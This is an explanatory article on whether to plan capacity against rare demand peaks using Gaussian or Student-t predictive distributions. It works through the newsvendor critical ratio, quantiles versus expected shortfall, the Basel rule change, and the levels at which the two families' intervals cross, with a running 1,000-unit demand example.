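# Gaussian or Student-t Predictive Distributions for Planning Against Rare Peaks

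## Planning from a predictive distribution, and the two families compared

A predictive distribution is a forecast that assigns probabilities to all possible values of a future quantity, such as tomorrow's electricity load or the evening traffic on a network link. Planners need the whole distribution rather than a single best guess, because a firm that builds for the average hour will run short in roughly half of all hours. How much more it should build depends on how far and how often demand can rise above the average, which depends on the distribution's shape as well as its centre and spread.

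The Gaussian, or normal, distribution is a bell curve whose tails thin out very fast. The Student-t is a similar bell with heavier tails, so it gives more probability to rare, very large values. Network engineers have long planned on the Gaussian. *Internet Traffic Volumes Are Not Gaussian* (2020), which argues for a skewed alternative, describes a bandwidth formula that works only if traffic is Gaussian. Current forecasting systems offer both families. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) compares them as output options for time-series foundation models, which are large neural networks that forecast many kinds of series.

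### From a forecast to a capacity

The running example is a service whose hourly demand has a mean of 1,000 units and a standard deviation of 100. The planner first picks a planning level, the desired probability that capacity will suffice in any one hour. This level follows from the critical ratio, which weighs the cost of a missing unit against the cost of a surplus one. The planner then sets capacity at the matching quantile, the value that demand stays below with that probability.

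With a Gaussian forecast, the quantile is the mean plus a fixed number of standard deviations. At the 99% level that number is 2.33, so the planner provides 1,233 units. Demand should then exceed capacity in 1% of hours, or about 88 hours a year. Each of these hours is called an exceedance. In an average hour, 233 units are unused.

Planning levels are one-sided, but forecasting software often reports two-sided intervals. A two-sided 95% interval leaves 2.5% of the probability beyond each end, so a planner who builds to its upper limit, here 1,196 units, has planned at the 97.5% level.

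### Coverage, calibration and sharpness

Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside a forecast interval or below a forecast quantile. A forecast under-covers if, for example, demand stays below its 99% quantile in only 97% of hours. A service planned to that quantile then runs short three times as often as intended. Calibration is the broader property that stated probabilities match observed frequencies. *Reducing reliability bias in assessments of extreme weather risk using calibrating priors* (Jewson, Sweeting and Jewson, 2025) illustrates its practical value with a government that runs 1,000 flood defences, each designed to have a 1% chance of failing in a year. The government can use that figure to budget for about ten failures a year only if the probabilities are calibrated.

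Sharpness is how concentrated the predictive distribution is, regardless of the outcome. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, set the aim of making the forecast as sharp as possible, subject to calibration. Most later work has adopted this aim.

Their simulation shows why calibration alone is too weak a test. On each of 10,000 occasions, they drew a number μ from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, representing the current state of the weather, and then drew the outcome from a Gaussian with mean μ and variance 1. An ideal forecaster saw μ and issued that second distribution. A "climatological" forecaster ignored μ and issued the long-run distribution every time, with mean 0 and variance 2. The central 90% intervals covered 90.0% of outcomes for the ideal forecaster and 90.7% for the climatological one, so coverage barely distinguished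 them. The ideal forecaster's intervals were narrower, with an average width of 3.29 compared with 4.65.

Besides being wider, the climatological forecast misstates the risk on individual occasions. Its 95% quantile is always 2.33, and over the long run outcomes exceed it the intended 5% of the time. But the calculated exceedance rate is 1% when μ is 0 and 37% when μ is 2. A planner who relied on this forecast would hold too much capacity in ordinary hours and far too little in busy ones, even though the long-run exceedance rate would be correct.

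Gneiting and colleagues conjectured that the sharpest calibrated forecast is the ideal one, and found that the conjecture depends on how strictly one defines calibration. A forecaster can satisfy any single one of their definitions and still issue forecasts sharper than the true distribution. *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle* (2020) gives a condition under which aiming for the sharpest calibrated forecast is sound. If outcomes follow each distribution on the occasions when the forecaster issues it, minimising expected loss is equivalent to maximising sharpness. Scoring rules put this aim into practice by combining calibration and sharpness in one number.

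### The two densities

The Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ has the density

f(x) = 1/(σ√(2π)) · exp(−(x−μ)²/(2σ²)).

The Student-t with centre μ, scale s and degrees of freedom ν has the density

f(x) = Γ((ν+1)/2) / (Γ(ν/2) · s√(νπ)) · (1 + (x−μ)²/(νs²))^(−(ν+1)/2).

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. The terms in front only make the total probability equal one. The tails are heavy when the degrees of freedom ν are small, and the curve approaches the Gaussian as ν grows.

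The scale s of a Student-t distribution is easy to mistake for its standard deviation, which is larger. *Bayesian estimation of a multivariate TAR model* (2025) gives the variance as s²ν/(ν−2), so the standard deviation is s√(ν/(ν−2)). This is 1.41 times the scale at ν = 4, but only 1.04 times at ν = 30. In the running example, a Student-t with ν = 4 needs a scale of 70.7 to have a standard deviation of 100, and its 99% quantile is then 1,265 units. A planner who enters 100 as the scale gets 1,375 units instead and buys 110 units too many.

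The k-th moment of a Student-t distribution exists only for ν above k, so the distribution has a mean only for ν above 1 and a standard deviation only for ν above 2. If demand had ν of 2 or less, the standard deviation of the record would not converge, however many years of data the planner collected. Quantiles exist for every ν, so the planner can still use one to set capacity from the forecast.

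The families differ most in how fast the probability of an exceedance falls with distance from the mean. For the Gaussian, the probability of exceeding the mean by more than x standard deviations falls roughly as exp(−x²/2). Far from the centre, the Student-t density falls as x^−(ν+1), so the exceedance probability falls as x^−ν. Doubling the distance there divides the exceedance probability by about 16 when ν = 4, whereas going from three to six standard deviations divides the Gaussian probability by more than a million. The table applies both distributions to the running example, with a standard deviation of 100 in each case.

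| Hourly demand above | Gaussian | Student-t, ν = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,300 units | 12 hours a year | 58 hours a year |
| 1,400 units | 1 hour in 3.6 years | 21 hours a year |
| 1,500 units | 1 hour in 400 years | 9 hours a year |
| 1,600 units | 1 hour in 116,000 years | 5 hours a year |

A planner who saw demand pass 1,500 units twice in one winter would have good reason to drop this Gaussian. But the Student-t also has an absurd implication. Because it is symmetric, it puts demand below zero for a little over half an hour a year.

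Nearer the mean, the order reverses, and the Gaussian puts demand above 1,100 units in 1,390 hours a year, compared with 1,008 for the Student-t. Because the standard deviation is fixed, the Student-t's extra probability far from the mean requires more probability close to the mean and less in between.

This makes it hard to say which of the two is sharper. *A Measure of Predictive Sharpness for Probabilistic Models* (2025) warns that entropy, a common measure of how spread out a distribution is, can reverse the sharpness ranking of distributions that concentrate their probability differently. The two distributions here are equally sharp by variance. The Student-t is sharper by entropy, since no distribution with the same variance has more entropy than the Gaussian, but the Gaussian is much sharper by the width of a 99.9% interval. For capacity, the useful measure is probably the distance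 from the mean to the planned quantile, because that is the capacity that sits idle in an average hour.

### Two routes to the Student-t

The Student-t, with its heavier tails, can be derived from Gaussian distributions in two ways, which have different implications for a planner.

One way is to let the variance be random. Suppose each hour has its own variance and, given that variance, demand is Gaussian. If the variance follows an inverse-gamma distribution (one over a gamma-distributed number) with parameters a and b, demand pooled over all hours follows a Student-t. *Scale Mixtures of Neural Network Gaussian Processes* (2021) gives the conversion as ν = 2a and s² = b/a.

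If u is s² divided by the hour's variance and z is (x−μ)/s, the Gaussian density is proportional to √u · exp(−uz²/2), and the probability density of u is proportional to u^(ν/2−1) · exp(−νu/2). Multiplying the two and integrating over u gives a standard gamma integral proportional to (ν + z²)^(−(ν+1)/2), which is the Student-t density up to a constant factor.

With a = 2 and b = 10,000 this reproduces the running example at ν = 4. The variance averages 10,000, so the pooled standard deviation is 100, but the standard deviation is about 77 in the median hour and above 200 in roughly one hour in 38. The turbulent hours supply most of the far tail. *Heavy-Tailed Flow Matching via Random Clocks* (2026) makes the general point that the problem is Gaussian once the hidden scale is fixed, and that the power-law tail comes from averaging over that scale. So a planner who could tell in advance which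 hours would be turbulent could use a Gaussian with the right spread for each of them.

The other way needs no turbulence at all. Suppose that demand is exactly Gaussian with a constant variance, but the planner knows neither the mean nor the variance and has only n independent past observations. The sample mean misses the true mean by a random amount, so the gap between the next value and the sample mean has variance σ²(1 + 1/n), slightly more than σ². The planner must also replace σ with the sample standard deviation, which is itself uncertain. Dividing the gap by the sample standard deviation times √(1+1/n) gives a quantity that follows a Student-t with n−1 degrees of freedom. An astrophysics paper, *A Bayesian Framework for Constraining Magnetar Magnetic Fields from Repeating FRB Statistics* (2026), reaches the same result by averaging the Gaussian over the plausible values of the mean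 and then of the variance. The quantile to plan on is

sample mean + sample standard deviation × √(1+1/n) × t,

where t is the standard Student-t quantile with n−1 degrees of freedom at the planning level. As Jewson and colleagues explain, the square root comes from uncertainty about the mean, and the switch from Gaussian to Student-t from uncertainty about the standard deviation.

If the sample mean is 1,000 units and the sample standard deviation is 100, the 99% quantile is 1,296 after 10 observations and 1,243 after 50, against 1,233 for a planner who treats the estimates as the truth. Even the ten-unit gap at n = 50 matters. Jewson and colleagues simulated thousands of samples of 50 Gaussian values and fitted a Gaussian to each by maximum likelihood (choosing the parameters that make the data most probable). New values exceeded the 1-in-100 level 1.35 times as often as stated, and the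 1-in-200 level 1.48 times as often. *Maximum Likelihood and Calibrating Prior Prediction Reliability Bias Reference Charts* (2025) finds that this excess is larger for smaller samples and further into the tail, and that in the extreme tail it is still not negligible at 100 observations.

The Student-t forecast removes this error. Sweeting and Jewson (2026) report in *The predictive discrepancy* that, for any family fully described by a centre and a scale, one choice of prior makes predictive probabilities match long-run frequencies at every level. For the Gaussian, that prior gives the formula above. The guarantee holds only if the data are independent and Gaussian.

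A planner therefore needs to know where a given ν came from. If it comes from random variance, it is a property of demand, and a longer record does not change it. If it comes from unknown parameters, it grows with the number of observations. Five observations of Gaussian demand give ν = 4, and a year of independent hourly values gives ν = 8,759, which is practically indistinguishable from a Gaussian. Real hourly values are not independent, because busy hours tend to follow busy hours, so a year of them is equivalent to fewer independent observations. The source of ν also affects the capacity required. With ν = 4 from five observations and a sample standard deviation of 100, the scale is 109.5 and the 99% quantile is about 1,410 units. With ν = 4 from random variance and a known standard deviation of 100, the quantile is the 1,265 units found earlier.

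### Calm hours and peaks

A Gaussian can give more cautious forecasts than a Student-t, even though the Student-t may seem the safer choice. In *A Primer on Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks (KANs) for Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting*, Vaca-Rubio, Pereira and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network to forecast satellite traffic, with either a Gaussian or a Student-t as its output, and used the forecasts to set thresholds for allocating capacity. The Gaussian version gave conservative forecasts, which they recommend for safety-critical use. The Student-t version gave sharper forecasts, which saved resources while demand was stable. For a service like the one in the running example, how much capacity does each family leave idle during calm hours, and how much demand does each fail to cover at peaks?

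## Setting the planning level from the costs

The amount of idle capacity a planner should accept in calm hours depends on the cost of running short. The newsvendor rule sets the planning level from the costs of shortage and surplus. It is named after a newspaper seller who orders copies before knowing how many people will want one. The seller loses a sale for each copy short and wastes money on each copy left over. Francis Edgeworth studied an early version of the problem in 1888, for a bank deciding how much cash to hold against withdrawals.

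### The newsvendor rule

Let q be the capacity, D the uncertain demand and F(q) the probability that demand is at most q. Each missing unit costs c_u and each unused unit costs c_o. The expected cost is

C(q) = c_u · E[max(D − q, 0)] + c_o · E[max(q − D, 0)].

Now suppose the planner adds one small unit of capacity. With probability 1 − F(q), demand is above q and the unit saves c_u. With probability F(q), it sits idle and costs c_o. Adding capacity pays as long as c_u(1 − F(q)) is larger than c_o F(q), so the expected cost is lowest where the two are equal:

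F(q) = c_u / (c_u + c_o).

The right-hand side is the critical ratio. The table shows the planning level for four cost ratios and the corresponding Gaussian capacity for the running example (mean 1,000 units, standard deviation 100).

| Shortage cost ÷ surplus cost | Planning level | Gaussian capacity | Hours short per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 90% | 1,128 units | 876 |
| 19 | 95% | 1,164 units | 438 |
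| 99 | 99% | 1,233 units | 88 |
| 999 | 99.9% | 1,309 units | 9 |

The level depends only on the costs, but which family then gives the larger capacity changes with the level.

A planner can easily count the cost of capacity twice. *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (2015), which mentions electricity reserves as an application, describes a user who pays for each unit of protection, whether or not it is needed, and suffers a loss on each unprotected unit. The best level is then one minus the ratio of cost to loss. If capacity costs 1 per unit and each missing unit causes a loss of 100, the best level is 99%. The newsvendor formula gives the same answer only if c_u is the net cost of a shortage, which is 99 because the planner saved 1 by not buying the missing unit.

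The expected cost is also proportional to a forecast score, the expected pinball loss. Pinball loss at level τ is τ for each unit by which the outcome exceeds the forecast quantile, and 1 − τ for each unit by which it falls short. Larumbe-Lizarraga, Pereira and Vaca-Rubio (2026), in *Goal-Oriented Probabilistic Forecasting for Dynamic PRB Allocation in 5G Networks*, show that if τ is the critical ratio, the operating cost is exactly (c_u + c_o) times the pinball loss. With c_u = 99, c_o = 1 and a capacity of 1,233 units, an hour with demand of 1,000 has a pinball loss of 0.01 × 233 = 2.33, and an hour with demand of 1,300 has a loss of 0.99 × 67 = 66.33. Multiplying by 100 gives the costs, 233 and 6,633. So when costs are linear, comparing two forecasts by their pinball loss at the planning level also compares what each would have cost to use.

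Few planners know their costs precisely, but they can afford moderate errors. If demand is Gaussian and the true cost ratio is 99, the best plan costs about 267 per hour. Planning at 99.9% instead raises that cost by 17%, and planning at 95% raises it by 40%, so a planner unsure of the ratio should probably lean towards the higher level.

The rule also applies when capacity stays fixed for a whole year. Expected costs add up over hours, so the planner needs the capacity q at which F(q), averaged over all hours, equals the critical ratio. This capacity is a quantile of the pooled distribution. A planner who can change capacity every hour should use each hour's forecast distribution instead.

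### When any shortage costs the same

Some shortages cost about the same however large they are. A contract may impose a fixed penalty for every hour in which the service fails, for example. Suppose that capacity costs c_o per unit per hour, used or not, and that any shortage costs K. The expected cost is then c_o q + K(1 − F(q)), which is lowest where

c_o = K f(q),

with f the probability density of demand. (The density must be falling at q, otherwise the condition marks a maximum.) If the planner pays only for unused units, the left-hand side becomes c_o F(q), which is almost the same at high levels.

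The density appears because an extra unit helps only if demand falls in the narrow range it covers. If demand far exceeds capacity, the planner pays K with or without the extra unit. This has an odd consequence for the choice of family, shown in the table, where c_o is 1 and both families have a standard deviation of 100.

| Cost of any shortage, K | Gaussian: capacity (hours short) | Student-t, ν = 4: capacity (hours short) |
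|---|---|---|
| 3,750 | 1,233 units (1.0%) | 1,215 units (1.9%) |
| 10,000 | 1,272 units (0.33%) | 1,279 units (0.84%) |
| 100,000 | 1,346 units (0.03%) | 1,475 units (0.13%) |

At the lowest penalty, the planner using the Student-t forecast builds less capacity than the one using the Gaussian and accepts almost twice as many hours of shortage. The Student-t has less density than the Gaussian around 1,200 units, so each extra unit of capacity there prevents fewer hours of shortage. The Student-t planner builds more only when the penalty is high enough to push capacity far into the tail.

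### When large shortages do extra harm

If costs are linear, a shortage of 200 units is exactly twice as bad as a shortage of 100. In practice it may be much more than twice as bad, if small shortages slow a service down and large ones stop it.

One response is to square the errors. *Statistical and Economic Evaluation of Time Series Models for Forecasting Arrivals* (2018) uses a family of losses for call centres that raise the size of the error to any power from one upwards. The best forecast is a quantile when the power is one and an expectile when it is two. *What is the best risk measure in practice?* (2013) defines the expectile as the point where τ times the average shortage equals (1 − τ) times the average surplus. For the Gaussian service, the expectile at τ = 0.99 is 1,172 units, well below the 99% quantile of 1,233, because squaring penalises large surpluses as well as large shortages,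 and large surpluses are far more common. An expectile is therefore a poor choice for a planner whose idle units all cost the same.

Such a planner can keep the surplus cost linear and square only the shortage. If a shortage of x units costs a·x², the best capacity satisfies

c_o F(q) = 2a · E[max(D − q, 0)].

The condition now includes both the probability of a shortage and its average size. With c_o = 1 and a = 1.46, a shortage of 10 units costs 146 and one of 100 units costs 14,600. The best capacity is again 1,233 units under the Gaussian, but about 1,402 under the Student-t with ν = 4. The gap is about 169 units, compared with only 32 under linear costs with a ratio of 99.

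A planner who believes that large shortages do extra harm but cannot write down a cost curve can use expected shortfall, the average demand in the worst 1 − p share of hours. Building to it does not minimise any of the costs above. It is a convention, but one that responds to how far demand goes beyond the quantile, which the quantile itself ignores. The formulas are

Gaussian: ES = μ + σ · φ(z) / (1 − p)

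Student-t: ES = μ + s · [g(t) / (1 − p)] · (ν + t²) / (ν − 1).

Here φ and g are the standard Gaussian and Student-t densities, and z and t are their quantiles at level p. Both formulas come from integrating x times the density from the quantile upwards. The integral is φ(z) for the Gaussian and (ν + t²)g(t)/(ν − 1) for the Student-t, because the derivative of (ν + x²)g(x)/(ν − 1) is −x·g(x). The Student-t formula, like the mean, needs ν above 1. Martin and Arora, in *Inefficiency and bias of modified value-at-risk and expected shortfall*, write the Student-t formula for the lower tail, using a density with two fewer degrees of freedom, and the two versions agree for ν above 2.

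Expected shortfall also gives the exact expected cost at the best capacity in the newsvendor problem, which is c_o times the expected shortfall at the planning level minus the mean, or c_o × (expected shortfall − mean). With a cost ratio of 99 and c_o = 1, this comes to 267 per hour if demand is Gaussian and 369 if it is Student-t with ν = 4. Idle capacity accounts for 233 of the Gaussian total and 266 of the Student-t total, and shortages account for the other 34 and 103. Both services run short in 1% of hours, but shortages cost about three times as much under Student-t demand because they are larger on average.

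### How far demand overshoots

The depth of shortages depends on the mean excess, the average amount by which demand exceeds a threshold u when it does exceed it. For a Gaussian, with u in standard deviations above the mean, the mean excess is φ(u)/(1 − Φ(u)) − u standard deviations, where φ and Φ are the standard normal density and cumulative distribution function. At high thresholds this is roughly 1/u, so it shrinks towards zero as u rises.

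For power-law tails, the mean excess grows with the threshold. Ghosh and Resnick (2009) show in *A Discussion on Mean Excess Plots* that if the exceedance probability falls as x^(−1/ξ), with ξ below 1, the mean excess approaches a straight line with slope ξ/(1 − ξ). The Student-t has ξ = 1/ν, so the slope is 1/(ν − 1), or one third when ν = 4.

| Capacity | Average overshoot, Gaussian | Average overshoot, Student-t, ν = 4 |
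|---|---|---|
| 1,300 units | 28 units | 114 units |
| 1,400 units | 23 units | 144 units |
| 1,500 units | 19 units | 175 units |
| 1,600 units | 16 units | 207 units |

Extra capacity makes shortages rarer under either distribution, but those that remain are smaller on average if demand is Gaussian and larger if it is Student-t. A planner facing heavy-tailed demand may therefore do better to spend some of the money on coping with shortages, such as a way to shed the least important load. The average size of a shortage when one occurs is called the mean excess, and the exponential distribution is the boundary case where it stays constant as capacity grows. *Consistency bands for the mean excess function* (2015) uses whether the mean excess rises or falls to tell heavy tails from light ones.

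### The Basel Committee's change of target

Bank regulators have already moved from a quantile to expected shortfall. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision sets international standards for the capital that banks hold against losses. For trading losses it used the 99% quantile, which finance calls value-at-risk. The Committee's *Fundamental review of the trading book* (2013) proposed replacing it with expected shortfall at 97.5%, because the quantile does not measure the size of losses in the tail. The Committee expected the new level to give "a broadly similar level of risk capture". The Basel Committee (2016) adopted the change, and the standard now in force, the Committee's *Internal models approach*, keeps the 97.5% level.

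Whether the two targets are in fact similar depends on the family. The table gives both in standard deviations above the mean.

| Distribution | 99% quantile | 97.5% expected shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 2.326 | 2.338 |
| Student-t, ν = 10 | 2.472 | 2.521 |
| Student-t, ν = 4 | 2.649 | 2.824 |
| Student-t, ν = 3 | 2.622 | 2.910 |

For the running example, the change adds one unit of capacity if demand is Gaussian, 17 if it is Student-t with ν = 4, and 29 if it is Student-t with ν = 3. The last two rows also show that a quantile can mislead, because going from ν = 4 to ν = 3 makes the tail heavier and raises the expected shortfall but slightly lowers the 99% quantile. *A Non-Gaussian Approach to Risk Measures* finds a related pattern in the value of ν at which the Student-t and Gaussian figures cross. That value depends strongly on the probability level when the figures are quantiles,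 and much less when they are expected shortfalls.

A planner can switch targets without changing capacity by finding the matching level. Assa, Lin and Wang (2022), in *Calibrating distribution models from PELVE*, study the multiplier that must be applied to the tail probability to keep the two targets equal. For a Gaussian at the 99% level it is about 2.5, so the Basel change is neutral for Gaussian losses. For a generalised Pareto distribution, a standard model of power-law tails, it is (1 − ξ)^(−1/ξ), or 3.16 when ξ = 1/4. The Student-t with ν = 4 is already close to this at 99%. Its multiplier is about 3.07, so its matching expected-shortfall level is 96.9%.

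No single planning level suits every case when the distributions have different tails. European insurance rules still use the quantile, and *PELVE from a regulatory perspective* (Laudagé and Sass, 2025) examines how a regulator should choose one expected-shortfall level for many insurers. When all the insurers in its case study had distributions from the same family, most of the methods gave similar answers and capital hardly changed. When some light-tailed distributions were replaced with heavy-tailed ones, the choice of method mattered a great deal. A company that sets one standard for many sites would face the same problem.

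Expected shortfall is harder to work with than a quantile. The Basel Committee expected it to give more stable results and often to be less sensitive to outliers, but *What is the best risk measure in practice?* reports that expected shortfall computed directly from past data is much more sensitive to one added observation. Both can be true because the Committee compared a 97.5% expected shortfall with a quantile further out, at 99%. In a record of 1,000 hours, the 97.5% expected shortfall averages the 25 worst hours, so small changes in individual hours largely cancel out. But if a faulty meter records the worst hour as 2,500 units instead of 1,500, the expected shortfall rises by 40 units and the 99% quantile does not change.

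Expected shortfall is also harder to score than a quantile. Pinball loss ranks forecasts of a quantile, but in general no score ranks forecasts of expected shortfall alone. *Elicitability and identifiability of tail risk measures* (Fissler, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes scores that work for the quantile and the expected shortfall as a pair, so a planner comparing forecasts of expected shortfall should ask for both numbers.

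### From hourly levels to yearly targets

A planning level means little without the period it applies to. A 99% level applied to each hour allows shortages in about 88 hours a year. If hours were independent, the chance of a year without any shortage would be 0.99^8,760, which is effectively zero.

If the target is an average of N short hours per year, the hourly planning level is 1 − N/8,760. An average of one short hour a year requires a level of 99.989%. The formula holds even if hours are dependent, because the expected number of short hours is the sum of each hour's probability of being short.

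If the target is a probability P of getting through the year with no shortage, and hours are independent, the hourly level p must satisfy p^8,760 = P, so

p = P^(1/8,760).

A 90% chance of a clean year requires an hourly level of 99.9988%. At that level, the choice of distribution family matters more than almost anything else in the plan. The Gaussian requires a capacity of 1,422 units, while the Student-t with ν = 4 requires about 2,575.

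Real peaks cluster because a heatwave or a popular broadcast raises demand for many hours in a row, so the second conversion no longer holds. Suppose short hours come in runs that average eight hours. The same number of short hours then falls into an eighth as many episodes, and the chance of a year without a shortage at the 99.9988% level is about 98.7% rather than 90%, which is more protection than the planner intended. An hourly level of about 99.990% is enough to reach 90%, and it lowers the Gaussian capacity to 1,373 units.

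Because short hours cluster, the number in any particular year can also be far from the average. An average of 88 short hours a year could come from nine years with 10 each and one year with 790. With linear costs, the newsvendor rule gives the same planning level whether or not the hours cluster, since the expected cost is the same. A firm that could not survive the year with 790 short hours needs a target for the year as a whole.

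The most direct way to set such a target is to forecast the year's highest demand and build to its 90% quantile, which avoids the conversion. But ten years of records contain only ten yearly peaks, so forecasting daily peaks is a reasonable compromise. A 90% chance of a year without a shortfall then requires building to the 90%^(1/365), or 99.971%, quantile of the daily peak. The planner no longer has to assume that hours within a day are independent, but still has to assume that one day's peak is independent of the next, which is false during heatwaves that last several days.

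## Which family gives the wider interval at which level

Once costs or a yearly target have set the planning level, which family requires more capacity at that level depends on what the two forecasts have in common. If they have the same scale, the Student-t is wider at every level above 50%. If they have the same standard deviation, the Student-t is narrower at moderate levels and wider only at very high ones.

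### With the same scale

Printed tables of the Student-t use a scale of 1. For ν = 4, they give a quantile of 2.132 at the 95% level, compared with 1.645 for the standard Gaussian. The corresponding values are 2.776 and 1.960 at 97.5%, 3.747 and 2.326 at 99%, and 7.173 and 3.090 at 99.9%. This comparison probably explains much of the Student-t's reputation for caution.

The random-variance derivation explains why the Student-t is always wider here. Let u again be s² divided by the hour's variance, where u averages 1 over all hours. In an hour with a given u, the probability that demand is more than x scales above the centre is 1 − Φ(x√u). For positive x this probability is a convex function of u, so a fall in u raises it by more than an equal rise in u lowers it. Its average over all hours, which is the Student-t probability, is therefore higher than its value at u = 1, which is the Gaussian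 probability, for every ν.

But the Student-t's standard deviation is larger than its scale, so this comparison mixes the effect of its shape with the effect of its larger spread. A planner who has measured a standard deviation of 100 and is choosing between the two shapes needs to compare them at that standard deviation.

### With the same standard deviation

To rescale a tabulated Student-t quantile to a distribution with standard deviation 1, the planner multiplies it by √((ν−2)/ν). The table shows the rescaled quantiles, and its last row gives the level at which each Student-t interval becomes wider than the Gaussian interval.

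| Planning level | Gaussian | Student-t, ν = 10 | Student-t, ν = 4 | Student-t, ν = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1.645 | 1.621 | 1.507 | 1.359 |
| 97.5% | 1.960 | 1.993 | 1.963 | 1.837 |
| 99% | 2.326 | 2.472 | 2.649 | 2.622 |
| 99.9% | 3.090 | 3.706 | 5.072 | 5.897 |
| Overtakes the Gaussian at | – | 96.4% | 97.5% | 98.2% |

In the running example, capacity is 1,000 plus 100 times the entry. At the 95% level, the Gaussian planner builds 1,164 units, while the Student-t planner builds 1,151 if ν = 4 and 1,136 if ν = 3. At 99%, the Student-t planner with ν = 4 builds 32 units more than the Gaussian planner. At 99.9%, the Gaussian planner builds 1,309 units and the Student-t planner builds 1,507.

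The 97.5% row gives the upper end of a two-sided 95% interval. With ν = 4, the two intervals differ by less than one unit at each end, so a planner who compares the forecasts by their 95% intervals will see almost no difference, even though the forecasts are 198 units apart at 99.9%. *Risk, VaR, CVaR and their associated Portfolio Optimizations* (Shaw, 2011) reports the same near-match in a table of financial losses and warns that a casual look at moderate levels could lead an analyst to think the Gaussian adequate or even conservative.

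Shaw also gives an exact formula for the quantile at ν = 4, which is handy in a spreadsheet. For a level p above 50%, let a = 4p(1−p). Then

t = √(q − 4), where q = (4/√a) · cos(⅓ · arccos √a).

At p = 0.99, a is 0.0396, q is 18.04 and t is 3.747. Dividing by √2 gives the 2.649 in the table.

For other values of ν the planner has to rely on software, and Shaw found that Excel's T.INV function ignored the decimals of ν, treating 3.9 as 3. A planner who then rescaled with 3.9 would build 1,317 units at the 99% level instead of 1,265. Fractional values come up often in practice. Heikkinen and Kanto published tables for them in *Value-at-risk estimation using non-integer degrees of freedom of Student's distribution*, and considered the values between four and five the most interesting for financial risk.

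In *Risk measures with non-Gaussian fluctuations*, Bormetti, Cisana and colleagues calculated, for several levels, the ν at which the Student-t and Gaussian quantiles are equal. It is 2.44 at the 99% level, 3.21 at 98%, 5.28 at 97% and 32.38 at 96%. For any larger ν, the Student-t is wider at that level. At 95% they report only that the value is far above 100, but no such ν exists, because the Gaussian is wider at every ν.

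Even at 99%, a Student-t with extremely heavy tails gives a narrower interval than a Gaussian with the same standard deviation. In Shaw's table, the 99% quantile for ν = 2.25 is 2.00 standard deviations, so the planner would build 1,200 units, 33 fewer than with the Gaussian. As ν approaches 2, a few enormous values account for nearly all of the variance, so the rest must lie very close to the mean to keep the standard deviation at 100. The low 99% quantile is not a sign of safety, because the same distribution has a 99.99% quantile of 15.85 standard deviations, against 3.72 for the Gaussian.

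Portfolio Probe's *An infelicity with Value at Risk* (2013) treats this behaviour as a defect of the quantile as a risk measure, and finds that expected shortfall has the same problem to a much smaller degree. The QRM Tutorial, a set of lecture slides on risk management, plots both measures for ν = 4 and shows that each exceeds its Gaussian counterpart only at high enough levels. For expected shortfall this happens above about 89%, so a planner who builds to expected shortfall at any usual level will build more capacity using the Student-t with ν = 4 than using the Gaussian.

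### Why the curves cross

The curves cross because, at equal variance, the Student-t also has more probability near the mean to balance its heavier tails. *Variation comparison between infinitely divisible distributions and the normal distribution* (2023) proves part of this by showing that, for every whole-number ν from 3 upwards, the Student-t has more of its probability within one standard deviation of the mean than the Gaussian, which has 68.27%. With ν = 4, the Student-t has 77%.

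In the running example with ν = 4, the Student-t density is above the Gaussian within 67 units of the mean, below it from 67 to 262 units away, and above it again beyond that. Demand exceeds 1,262 units in about 90 hours a year under the Student-t and 38 under the Gaussian. Lowering the threshold from 1,262 adds demand levels that are more likely under the Gaussian, so the difference shrinks until it reaches zero at 1,195 units, where the quantile curves cross.

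For large ν there is a simple formula for the crossing. Ouimet (2022), in *Refined normal approximations for the Student distribution*, expanded the Student-t around the Gaussian with the same mean and variance. At a distance of z standard deviations above the mean, the exceedance probability of the Student-t is larger by approximately

φ(z) · (z³ − 3z) / (4ν).

The sign depends only on z³ − 3z, which is negative for z between 0 and √3 and positive above √3. As ν grows, the crossing therefore approaches √3 (about 1.732) standard deviations, the 95.84% level. For smaller ν, the crossing is higher.

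The planner can approximate the Student-t quantile, scaled to unit variance, by adding (z³ − 3z)/(4ν) to the Gaussian quantile z. With ν = 10, this gives 2.467 at the 99% level, close to the exact 2.472. At 99.9% it gives 3.60 instead of 3.71, so the approximation is too low far in the tail, where the choice of family matters most.

In *A note on the use of the Modified Value-at-Risk*, Cavenaile and Lejeune (2010) found the same 95.84% threshold using the Cornish-Fisher expansion, a formula that adjusts a Gaussian quantile z for skewness and excess kurtosis (a measure of tail weight that is zero for the Gaussian). The kurtosis term is (z³ − 3z)/24 times the excess kurtosis. The factor (z³ − 3z)/24 is negative for z between 0 and √3, the 95.84% quantile, so heavier tails reduce the measured risk in that range. Cavenaile and Lejeune advise against ever using the formula below 95.84%.

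The advice makes sense for investors, who dislike kurtosis and want a measure that rises with it. But the formula gets the direction right there, because the exact Student-t quantiles move the same way. A planner whose costs put the level at 95% needs less capacity if demand is heavy-tailed than if it is Gaussian with the same standard deviation.

### What the wrong family costs

Suppose the planner has the right mean and standard deviation but picks the wrong shape, either a Gaussian when the true distribution is Student-t or the reverse. The table shows the hours of shortage per year in the running example for each mistake.

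| Planning level | Hours intended | Gaussian plan, Student-t demand (ν = 4) | Student-t plan (ν = 4), Gaussian demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 438 | 353 | 577 |
| 97.5% | 219 | 220 | 217 |
| 99% | 88 | 132 | 35 |
| 99.9% | 9 | 52 | 1 hour in 580 years |

At the 95% level, demand exceeds the Gaussian plan less often than stated. At 99% it exceeds the plan about 1.5% of the time, and at 99.9% about 0.6% of the time, six times the stated rate. Even with the fairly light tails of a Student-t with ν = 30, demand exceeds the Gaussian's 99.9% quantile about 1.6 times as often as stated.

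Choosing the wrong family looks less serious at 99% when measured in money than in hours. With linear costs, one unit of cost per idle unit and a cost ratio of 99, using the Gaussian plan when demand is Student-t raises the expected cost by 2% over the best plan. The opposite mistake raises it by 4%. Errors of 32 units hardly matter here because, near the best capacity, the cost of a little more idle capacity is roughly offset by the savings from avoided shortages. At 99.9%, with a cost ratio of 999, the increases are 47% and 51%. A planner at 99% therefore probably needs to spend little time on the choice of family, provided large shortages do no extra harm. At 99.9% either mistake is expensive, and wrongly choosing the Student-t to be safe costs about as much as wrongly choosing the Gaussian.

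### Evidence from share and bond returns

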